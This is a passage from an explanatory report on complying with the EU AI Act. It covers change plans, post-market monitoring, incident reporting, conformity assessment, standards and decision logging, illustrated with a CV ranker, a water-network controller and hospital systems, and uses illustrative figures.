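The extension to all vacancies is the hardest case to classify as a substantial modification or not. The retailer hasn't altered the software, and the definition starts from "a change to an AI system". But the definition also treats a modified purpose as sufficient, and the vendor's evidence concerns shop assistants, so it gives little reason to trust a ranking of accountants. Even if the extension is not a substantial modification, the retailer is breaching its separate duty as a deployer to follow the instructions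 for use.

A vendor can influence most of these answers through what it includes in the first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines how vendors and customers share the burden of later reassessment. Vendors also have an incentive to list every imaginable change as foreseen, but listing a change shouldn't be enough. If HR can set a weight anywhere from 0 to 100 and the vendor tested only the default, nobody has assessed the other settings. Recital 128 requires the provider of a self-learning system to have both determined and assessed the planned changes, and the same standard should apply to settings that customers can change.

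### When one system feeds another

In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. System B uses that estimate when suggesting anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises alarms. It applies tighter thresholds to patients A classed as high-risk and looser ones to the rest, to spare staff needless alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. A's vendor then recalibrates A on a larger, more recent patient population, under a change plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

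Invented figures show how this improvement could make the ward more dangerous. Suppose A used to class 300 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, of whom 60 deteriorated after surgery, and 700 as low-risk, of whom 14 did. C detects 95 per cent of deteriorations at its tight threshold and 80 per cent at its loose one, so it missed 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 patients on average. The recalibrated A correctly predicts a lower risk of death for 100 of the high-risk patients than it did before, and moves them to the low-risk class. Ten of them still deteriorate on the ward. C now misses 5 per cent of 50 and 20 per cent of 24, or 2.5 + 4.8 = 7.3 patients on average, about a quarter more than before, although A has improved and C has not changed.

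C's vendor chose the loose threshold for patients A classed as low-risk before its update, but that class now includes people who are more likely to deteriorate. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, because A's update followed its plan and C has not changed. Schnurr leaves open where the modification lies in such a chain and how to divide responsibility for it.

Article 72 comes closest to filling this gap, because it requires a provider's monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But this helps little if C's vendor doesn't know that A has been updated. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain. Its contracts should require vendors to notify it of every recalibration, and it should test each recalibration by running old cases through all four systems before accepting it. A's change plan could also limit how many patients an update may move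 from one class to another.

### The American change control plan

The United States has a more developed system for approving changes to medical devices in advance. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends three parts:

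- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes and explains whether they will be automatic or manual, and the same on every device or different at each site;
- a modification protocol, which sets out the data, retraining and test methods, the acceptance criteria and the procedure for releasing an update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

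The guidance does not exclude continuous learning, since a plan may include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. But the FDA expects each planned modification to be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. Scheduled retraining with a test before each release meets that condition much more easily than a model that updates itself after every patient. In 2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed a thousand entries, but only dozens had an authorised plan.

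A European change plan resembles an FDA plan in content but has a different reviewer. The FDA examines the plan before it authorises the device. In the EU, recruitment systems go through internal control, so the CV-ranking company would write, assess and approve its own plan. European medical devices often have an outside assessor, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the assessment rules of the AI Act and of device law apply to devices that continue to learn.

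### A sample plan for the CV ranker

The plan below shows the kind of detail that would let an authority check a quarterly release. The figures are illustrative, because the Act sets none and the relevant standards are unfinished. The version that went through the first conformity assessment, here called the assessed version, gives the correct result for 92 per cent of test applicants.

| Element | Rule |
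|---|---|
| Permitted change | New parameters for the existing model, once a quarter. A new architecture, type of input or job category falls outside the plan. |
| Data rule | Applications for office jobs from the past 24 months, with the same fields as before. At least 5 per cent come from applicants whom employers chose for interview at random, whatever their rank. |
| Test set | 10,000 recent applications, kept out of training and renewed every year. Two trained recruiters judge each applicant without seeing the ranking. The assessed version and the new version both process the same set. |
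| Performance limits | Accuracy of at least 90 per cent, and no more than 1 percentage point below the assessed version at the unfavourable end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. |
| Subgroup limits | For each sex and age band with at least 1,000 test cases, accuracy no more than 3 points below the assessed version, again at the unfavourable end of the interval. The share of each group in the top fifth of the ranking may fall by no more than 2 points. |
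| Release | Two weeks in which the new version runs alongside the old one and recruiters do not see its output. |
| Rollback | The company keeps the previous version ready, restores it within 24 hours if the new one breaches a limit in service, and informs the employers concerned. |

The limits determine how large the test set must be. If q is the share of test cases in which exactly one of the two versions is right, and n is the number of cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/n). With q at 4 per cent, 10,000 cases give a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.4 points, which is small enough to enforce a one-point limit. With 2,000 cases the margin would be ±0.9 points, nearly as large as the limit. A subgroup of 1,000 has a margin of about ±1.2 points, so its limit has to be wider. Bias in smaller groups is harder to detect, and the company would have to examine those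 groups by other means, such as pooling several years of data.

To extend the subgroup tests to ethnic origin or disability, the company would need sensitive data that data protection law normally restricts. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

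The silent trial avoids a legal problem with live experiments, because the recruiter never sees the trial ranking and so can't act on it. Software companies often run live experiments by sending some users a new version and comparing the results. The Act exempts development work before release but not testing in real-world conditions, and Schnurr notes that such an experiment on a system already in use could count as deploying a modified system.

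The random interviews in the data rule address the feedback loop in retraining. Without them, a model that wrongly marks down applicants with career gaps would be retrained on few examples of such applicants succeeding, and would repeat the error. Where Article 15(4) applies, the provider must also address any loop it cannot eliminate with "appropriate mitigation measures". That article concerns systems that continue to learn, and it is doubtful whether it covers quarterly retraining by engineers. Article 10 applies either way, because providers must examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Random interviews take employers' time, but they provide evidence about applicants who would otherwise have ranked too low to be interviewed.

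### How small losses add up

The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the limit. Suppose the plan requires the company to compare each release with the previous one and allows a measured loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy. If eight updates over two years each lose 0.9 points, all of them pass, but accuracy falls from 92 to 84.8 per cent and the share of applicants whom the system misclassifies almost doubles. If the company instead compares every release with the assessed version, the second update fails because the total loss has reached 1.8 points.

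The company therefore has to keep the assessed model as well as its old test results. Applicants change over the years, so a fair comparison means running both versions on the same recent test set. The plan also needs the fixed floor of 90 per cent, because if the labour market changed so much that both versions got worse together, comparing them could miss the decline.

American law also guards against gradual decline. A manufacturer can obtain clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

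Schnurr instead proposes checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, and acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline detects a measurable loss sooner and adds little work, since the company tests each release anyway. The periodic check would still be useful for changes that the chosen metrics miss. Schnurr also recommends generally keeping routine updates outside the regime for substantial modifications. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which benefit from a lenient rule, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper is Schnurr's own responsibility. The recommendation is reasonable if companies measure updates against a fixed baseline, but much less so if they don't.

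### Monitoring in service

Tests before release cannot show how a system will perform later, so Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a binding template for this plan, but the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use.

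Drift is easiest to detect when predictions can soon be compared with what happened. The water controller predicts the pressure a minute ahead, and a sensor then measures it. A standard method keeps a running total, S, of how far the prediction errors exceed their normal level. If the average error is normally 0.10 bar and the utility tolerates another 0.02, the total after each reading is S = max(0, previous S + error − 0.12). Normal errors keep S near zero. If the error rises to 0.15 bar and stays there, S grows by 0.03 a minute and reaches an alarm limit of 0.60 after twenty minutes. A check on single readings might never detect such a small rise.

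Employers may need a year to find out whether a new employee performs well. In the meantime, the CV-ranking company can watch for changes in the applicants. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b) over bands of applicants, where b is a band's share of applicants at the time of assessment and a is its share now. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants at the time of assessment had under five years' experience, 30 per cent had five to fifteen, and 20 per cent had more. If the shares are now 35, 35 and 30 per cent, the index is about 0.10. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values from 0.10 to 0.25 indicate a moderate shift and higher values indicate a large one.

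An alarm of this kind is only a reason to investigate, because the system may still rank the new mix of applicants well. Missing a real problem is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a job changes and a skill that used to predict success no longer matters, the rankings may become worse even though the applicants look the same. The company can detect this only from outcomes, so it should also collect early ones, such as probation results, and compare each group of new employees with earlier groups after the same number of months.

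Outcomes for accepted applicants can't be used to estimate how many suitable people the system ranked too low. Random interviews help here too. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, and employers interview the top 1,000 plus 180 chosen at random from the other 9,000 (2 per cent). If nine of the 180 prove suitable, each represents 50 applicants, so the system probably ranked about 450 suitable people too low. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 160 to 740. Lenders face the same problem, because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

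### Reporting serious incidents

Some failures require a report to the authorities. The recital on monitoring at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the kind of incident and runs from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of it:

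- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious incidents.

The provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and add to it later. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

A burst main is easy to recognise as an incident, even if lawyers may argue over whether the disruption was irreversible. Discrimination by a CV ranker is harder to spot because it may show up only across thousands of decisions, and the company might first learn of it from its own quarterly test. The monitoring plan should specify who decides whether such a finding is a reportable infringement, because the fifteen-day reporting period may already have started while statisticians are still checking the result.

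Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. Under the amended Act, they go instead to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, if the same company or group develops both the CV ranker and the general-purpose model it is built on. Reports about the water controller still go to the national authority, whichever model it uses, because the AI Office does not have this role for critical infrastructure.

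Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An online-learning controller could put the provider in breach of that rule, because its next update may overwrite the parameters that caused the burst. The utility therefore needs a procedure that stops the learning and saves the controller's exact state as soon as an incident occurs, while a fixed fallback controller or an operator keeps the water flowing.

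## Passing the conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is largely a review of work the provider has already done. Before anyone checks the CV ranker, the provider must analyse the system's risks, examine its data, test the model, write the technical file and set up a quality management system. The provider then signs a declaration and registers the system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording of these duties.

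### Risks and data

The risk analysis under Article 9 covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Even when used as intended, the CV ranker might mark down people who took time out to care for children. A recruiter might also misuse it by reading only the top ten applications.

The article also requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, and then to add controls for what remains. The provider must inform deployers as well and, where appropriate, train them. If retraining would stop the model from penalising career gaps, a warning in the instructions is not enough. Finally, the provider must judge that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, is acceptable, a term the Act does not define.

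Under Article 10, the provider must examine where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. The last point is especially difficult in recruitment. If the training data use supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, and supervisors rate part-time staff lower for the same work, the model will learn to do the same. Adding more such ratings would not correct this bias.

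The data must also suit the place and setting of use. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data from that setting. A company that sells in Portugal but has data only from German applications cannot use the presumption. The legal basis for using sensitive data in bias tests takes effect before the high-risk rules do, so the company can start those tests now.

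### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

In Article 15, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. To test it, the company could convert 1,000 CVs from one file format to another and count how many applicants leave the top fifth of the ranking. File format is unrelated to ability, so every such move is an error. The water utility would test its controller with frozen, late and missing sensor readings.

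The cybersecurity requirement covers attacks specific to learned systems. For example, an applicant can paste keywords from the job advertisement into a CV in white text, which the program reads but the recruiter doesn't see. Someone with access to a customer's hiring records could also enter false outcomes, which would corrupt the next quarterly retraining. If a product meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, its provider does not have to prove again that it meets any cybersecurity requirements already covered by its declaration under that law.

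*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes to all of these questions and still have a poor system, because none of them requires a minimum result.

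### Choosing an accuracy figure for the CV ranker

Since the Act gives no accuracy figure, the company has to choose one and defend it. Suppose it uses the 10,000 test applications from its change plan. The two recruiters on the panel, with a third to settle disagreements, find 2,000 applicants suitable for an interview. The system is right about an applicant if it places a suitable one in the top fifth or an unsuitable one below it. The results are invented:

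| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| In the top fifth | 1,600 | 400 |
| Below the top fifth | 400 | 7,600 |

The system is right about 9,200 applicants, an accuracy of 92 per cent, but a program that rejected everybody would score 80 per cent. Accuracy also doesn't show how many suitable people the system misses, which is the error that matters most to applicants. The company should therefore also use recall, the share of suitable applicants who reach the top fifth. Here it is 80 per cent, so the system misses one suitable person in five.

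One defensible way to set a threshold is to compare the system with the practice it would replace. Suppose recruiters working alone, each with a share of the same applications, put 1,440 of the 2,000 suitable people in their top fifth. Their recall is 72 per cent and their accuracy 88.8 per cent. The company wants its system to do better, so it requires at least 90 per cent accuracy and 75 per cent recall, overall and for each age band. Article 9(8) requires thresholds to be defined in advance, so the company should record and date them before it runs the model on the test set.

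The overall results pass. The 95 per cent margins are about ±0.5 points for accuracy and ±1.8 for recall, so both results are above the minimums even at the low end. But recall is only 70 per cent for applicants over 55. The test set includes 1,000 of them, of whom 200 are suitable. The system places 160 of them in the top fifth, and 140 of those are suitable. It makes 80 errors in this group, so its accuracy is 92 per cent, the same as overall. If the company had tested accuracy alone, it would have found no difference between older applicants and the rest.

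The company now has to correct the model and test it on fresh applications, because a model adjusted until it passes a particular test may do well only on that test. Suppose the overall results stay the same and recall for older applicants rises to 79 per cent. Under Articles 13 and 15, the company must declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could affect them and, when appropriate, results for particular groups. It could write:

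> We tested the system on 10,000 applications for office jobs. It agreed with a panel of recruiters on 92 per cent of applicants. It placed 80 per cent of suitable applicants in the top fifth (79 per cent of those over 55), so we expect it to miss about one in five. We have not tested it for management posts or for CVs translated by machine.

Annex IV requires the technical file to describe why these metrics are appropriate. Several choices are still open to dispute. Agreement with recruiters doesn't measure success in the job, and a system that shared the panel's prejudices would score well. Outperforming a recruiter working alone shows little if recruiters are bad at reading CVs. Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the state of the art, so a recall of 80 per cent would be harder to defend if competitors reached 90 per cent on similar applications.

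### The technical file and the quality management system

The technical file describes one system, including its test results, its general logic, what the provider designed it to optimise, the origin of the data, the oversight measures and the monitoring plan. The responsible persons must date and sign all test reports. The file must also explain trade-offs, such as a decision to give up some accuracy to find more suitable older applicants. The provider keeps the file for ten years after the system reaches the market. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies that have just outgrown that category, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

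The quality management system covers the organisation. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, including procedures for design, testing, data management and modifications, and a framework that makes named levels of management and staff responsible for each element. In practice, this framework determines who can stop a release that fails a test. The duty is proportionate to the provider's size. Banks and other financial institutions can fulfil most of it through the internal governance rules they already follow.

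### Who checks

| System | Procedure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including the CV ranker and the water controller | Internal control, Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
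| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as the insulin algorithm | The procedure in the sector law, with the AI requirements added | Whoever the sector law prescribes, often a notified body |

Internal control has three steps, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring match the file. The provider does not have to show any of this to anyone outside the company before selling the system.

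Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can obtain full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can also require further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and assesses changes that could affect compliance.

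For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. If a biometric system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but delegates the work to a notified body at the provider's expense.

Among Annex III systems, late standards change the assessment route only for biometric ones. A biometric provider with no standards or common specifications to apply has to go to a notified body, while the CV-ranking company assesses itself whether or not standards exist.

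### Whether providers should assess themselves

The legislators defended internal control in recital 125 of the original Act. They argued that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but that these AI systems posed different risks, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment at first. Also, if every recruitment and credit-scoring system needed a certificate and few bodies could issue one, providers might wait a long time to sell a compliant system. And a provider knows its model and customers better than an outside assessor would.

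Internal control, however, leaves the most contestable decisions to the provider, which gains from a favourable result. In the example, the company chose the metrics, the minimums, the recruiters on the panel and the groups to examine. A less careful company could have measured only accuracy and declared the first version compliant. Market surveillance authorities may catch such a case, but only after employers have used the system on real applicants. Outside assessment also involves a conflict of interest, because the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body.

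The capacity argument is convincing for 2027, but it concerns only timing. Article 43(6) already allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the resources. A partial extension would make sense for recruitment. An outside body could examine only the choice of metrics, the thresholds and the test results, where the provider's discretion most affects the outcome.

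### Declaration and registration

The provider issues the EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility. For a system that processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. Whoever signs the declaration for the CV ranker should therefore see the data protection analysis first.

The company then enters the system in the EU database. The entry gives the system's purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. It also includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. Since the instructions state the system's accuracy, a rejected applicant or a researcher can look it up. This partly makes up for the lack of an outside check, although two vendors' figures are comparable only if they used the same metrics on similar applications. The public can't look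 up the water controller in the same way, because Article 49 requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered nationally.

### Which standards exist

The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies, announced its publication on 30 July. The date that matters legally is when the Official Journal cited it, which was 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

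Even so, the legal effect of the citation is not entirely clear. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both, so the legislators evidently expected a quality management standard to provide one. On either reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its system is accurate.

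The other standards are less advanced. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Denmark's national standards body, gave their status on 10 July:

| Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Public consultation until 20 August |
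| Bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284) | With the Commission; public consultation expected in September |
| Human oversight; accuracy and robustness | No separate draft listed |

In October, all of them were still in development. One cause of the delay is that the standards bodies began work before the law was final. The Commission's first request concerned the proposal for the Act, according to its *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt the others by about the end of August 2027 to give providers a presumption of conformity on 2 December, and providers would still need time to apply them.

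Until then, the company can use EN 18286 for its organisation and the presumptions for data and cybersecurity where they fit. For everything else, Annex IV requires the company to describe its own solutions in detail and list the other standards it applied. The draft standards are useful evidence of current practice, but they have no legal force and may change. An international certificate is not a substitute. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office found the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act.

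The Commission may fill the gaps with common specifications only if it expects no standard to be cited within a reasonable period. Such specifications would bind providers more tightly than standards do, because a provider who departed from them would have to justify that its own solution was at least equivalent.

### Notified bodies and their codes

A notified body may assess only the kinds of system for which a national authority has designated it. The new Annex XIV lists these kinds by code. Eleven AIP codes correspond to the product laws in Section A, three AIB codes to types of biometric system, and eight AIH codes to the underlying technology, such as systems that process text or images. To assess the insulin algorithm, a body would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and the codes for the technology the algorithm uses.

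AIH 0205 covers "AI systems that learn from their environment", a phrase the European Union did not define. It could mean systems that keep learning in service, or systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, often in a simulator before release. The second reading would include a pump controller that was trained this way and then frozen. Under either reading, a body assessing an insulin algorithm that adapts to each patient should hold the code. The code defines a field of competence but does not prescribe a test. It would not be used in the utility's assessment, because the water controller goes through internal control even if it learns online.

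Article 35 requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies, but no total for the AI Act could be found in early December 2026. In explaining the amendments, the Commission reported delays in designating assessment bodies. The EU therefore allowed bodies already notified under Section A laws to assess compliance with AI requirements, provided that their independence and competence had been assessed during the earlier notification process. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

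Recital 18 of the amending regulation describes the temporary power as lasting eighteen months from July 2026, so it would expire before the high-risk rules for products begin in August 2028. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but does not clearly end the power. A manufacturer of insulin pumps should therefore ask its notified body early whether the body has applied, and for which codes.

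### What the assessment costs

The best-known cost estimates predate the final Act. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The memorandum's estimate is therefore a poor guide to a new provider's total cost.

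The CV ranker's test set alone would cost more than the Commission's figure. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on each of 10,000 applications, they need 1,000 hours in total, which costs €40,000 at €40 an hour. The change plan requires a new set every year. Using 2,000 applications would reduce the cost to €8,000, but the set would include only about 40 suitable applicants over 55. The margin of error on their recall would widen from about ±6 points to ±13, too wide to tell whether the system treats them much worse than everyone else.

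## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A conformity assessment shows how a system performed on test cases, but it can't show why the CV ranker put one applicant in 90th place or why the water controller opened a valve a minute before a main burst. Explaining those decisions requires records from the time they were made. The AI Act requires some of these records, but a provider can keep everything the Act expressly requires and still be unable to reproduce any of its system's decisions.

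### What the Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events, known as logging, throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the three purposes the logged events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale;
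- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation.

If the utility chose the online-learning controller, it would have a reason under the first purpose to log how much each update changes the parameters, because an update outside the planned limits could be a substantial modification.

The Act prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The CV-ranking company must work out for itself which events to log for the three purposes.

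Provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets this duty for providers (activemind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers. If the company hosts the ranker on its own servers, it controls most of the logs, and an employer may hold only records of what its recruiters did in their own HR software. Flux Point Studios, a vendor of record-keeping software, notes that a system's lifetime often outlasts the customer's contract, so employers should secure the right to export their logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention as one of those gaps.

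Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can properly collect, store and interpret the logs, so a file of numeric codes would need a key.

Article 18 requires the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies to be kept for ten years, like the technical file. The list does not mention the trained model. A company could therefore delete its April model when it releases the July one, keep every log and document for the required time, and still be unable to rerun a decision made in May. Keeping the models costs very little, since ten years of quarterly releases take only 20 GB if each version takes 500 MB.

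The log also has to show which version of the model made each decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, concludes that the Act points towards a need for "model version attestation" (proof of which model was running) but does not define it. One solution is to store a hash of the model file with every decision. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's data, and changing even one parameter gives a completely different hash.

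### What it takes to replay a decision

To replay a decision, an engineer runs the same version of the system on the same input and checks that the output is the same. If the log shows only that an applicant came 90th, an engineer with a working replay can remove a two-year career gap from the input, run the system again and see whether the applicant rises to 30th.

| What to store | Why the CV ranker needs it |
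|---|---|
| The CV file, and the fields the software extracted from it | The model reads the extracted fields, which may contain errors |
| The other applicants on the list | An applicant's place depends on the competition |
| Model version and hash | The company releases a new model every quarter |
| Thresholds and settings | Employers can adjust weights and cut-offs |
| Random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices | The system may break ties at random |
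| Versions of all other software, and the type of hardware | Either can change the result |
| Scores as well as ranks | Ranks hide how close two applicants were |
| What the recruiter did, and when | The recruiter may have departed from the ranking |

The first row needs two records because software may misread a CV, for example by missing one of the applicant's jobs and so creating the career gap. If the company stored only the extracted fields, a replay would reproduce the low score without revealing the mistake. If it stored only the CV, an improved version of the extraction software might find the missing job, and the replay would no longer match the original.

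The Act does not expressly require the last row for recruitment systems, but without it nobody could later tell how often recruiters departed from the ranking. Recording only times and clicks is not enough. A log might show a ranking at 10:02, a recruiter opening it at 10:04 and rejection emails at 10:05, but not whether the recruiter approved the rejections or the software sent them automatically. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a record can comply with the wording of the logging duty and still fail as evidence of oversight. Each entry should state what kind of act it records and which decision it concerns. The paper bases this on Article 14, on human oversight, and does not claim that Article 12 requires it.

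Other researchers have turned the Act's duties into checklists. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps automatically, flags logs that record only samples, do not link inputs to outputs or do not identify the system version. It also requires logs to include an operator's identity and "risk flags", which goes further than Article 12. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds a check on lineage, the record of which data went into which model. Lineage matters for the ranker because its retraining has a feedback loop.

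### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with complete records, a replay on another machine may give a slightly different score. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.

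Real machines keep more digits, but a learned model may need millions of additions for one output. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts, and how they split them depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes the number of cases processed at once. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, even with the same random seed.

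The differences are usually tiny, but they can make two applicants with almost equal scores swap sides of a cut-off. The company can reduce these differences by choosing slower settings that fix the order of calculation and by keeping a machine of the original type. It should also decide in advance how close a replay must come to the logged score, for example within 0.0001. Replaying a few decisions every month would reveal a missing library or an unrecorded setting before an applicant disputes a result.

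### Recording a controller that keeps learning

The water controller acts once a minute, but the utility records its inputs every second because a pressure surge can start and end between two decisions. With 200 inputs of four bytes each, the log grows by 200 × 4 × 86,400 bytes, or about 69 MB, a day. Six months of logs take up 12.6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. To replay the frozen controller's decisions, the utility needs little more than these readings, the model file, the settings and the resulting commands.

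An online-learning controller's parameters may change every minute. To replay a decision it made at 14:37, engineers need the parameters it had then. They can load a saved copy of those parameters, called a snapshot, or start from an earlier snapshot and repeat every update up to the decision in the original order.

For a small model, the utility can save everything. One million parameters take 4 MB, and the training algorithm may need another 8 MB for the running averages it keeps. A snapshot every minute would then take about 17 GB a day, or 3.2 TB in six months. With a thousand times as many parameters, six months would take more than 3,000 TB, so the utility would have to save snapshots less often and repeat the updates in between.

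Repeating updates is much harder than storing data because each update starts from the result of the last one, including its rounding errors. If the learner enlarged every difference by 1 per cent at each update, a difference of 0.0000001 would still be negligible after an hour but would reach about 0.17 after a day, or 1,440 updates. Many learners shrink such differences instead, but the utility would have to test whether its own does.

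The record of updates must also be complete, including the data and random numbers behind each update, any updates the system skipped, and any store of older readings the learner draws from. The utility can save a 32-byte hash of the parameters after every update and use the hashes to find the first update at which a replay differs from the original.

The updates are worth keeping even if the utility has a snapshot for every minute. A snapshot lets engineers reproduce what the controller did at 14:37, but they may have to trace the updates back to a faulty sensor that had been reading low for a week to find out how the controller came to behave that way.

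### Event recorders in aircraft and cars

Air accident investigators have long used flight records to reconstruct what a machine did. A large airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data, such as altitude, control positions and autopilot mode, in a case built to survive a crash and fire. Engineers wrote the rules that a conventional autopilot follows, so investigators can work out from these data what it should have done. For a learned controller, they would also need the exact model in use.

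The recorder is also separate from the systems it records. The utility should likewise run its logger on a different machine with its own power supply, so that the log continues if the controller crashes.

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a collision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars with that function to keep a separate record of when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. This record helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it does not include the camera images an engineer would need to reconstruct why the system missed an obstacle.

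Those images are hard to store. Eight cameras, each taking 30 two-megapixel images a second at three bytes per pixel, produce more than 5 TB an hour before compression. A practical recorder would continuously overwrite old data and preserve the last thirty seconds, about 43 GB, when something went wrong. The utility doesn't have to discard its pressure and flow readings this way, because they take up so little space.

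### Language models and agents

If the company built its ranker on a large language model, it would have to log the entire prompt, including its own hidden instructions and any documents the software added. It would also have to log the settings that control how randomly the model picks each word. One different word can change all the words after it, so a rounding difference may lead to a different assessment of the applicant.

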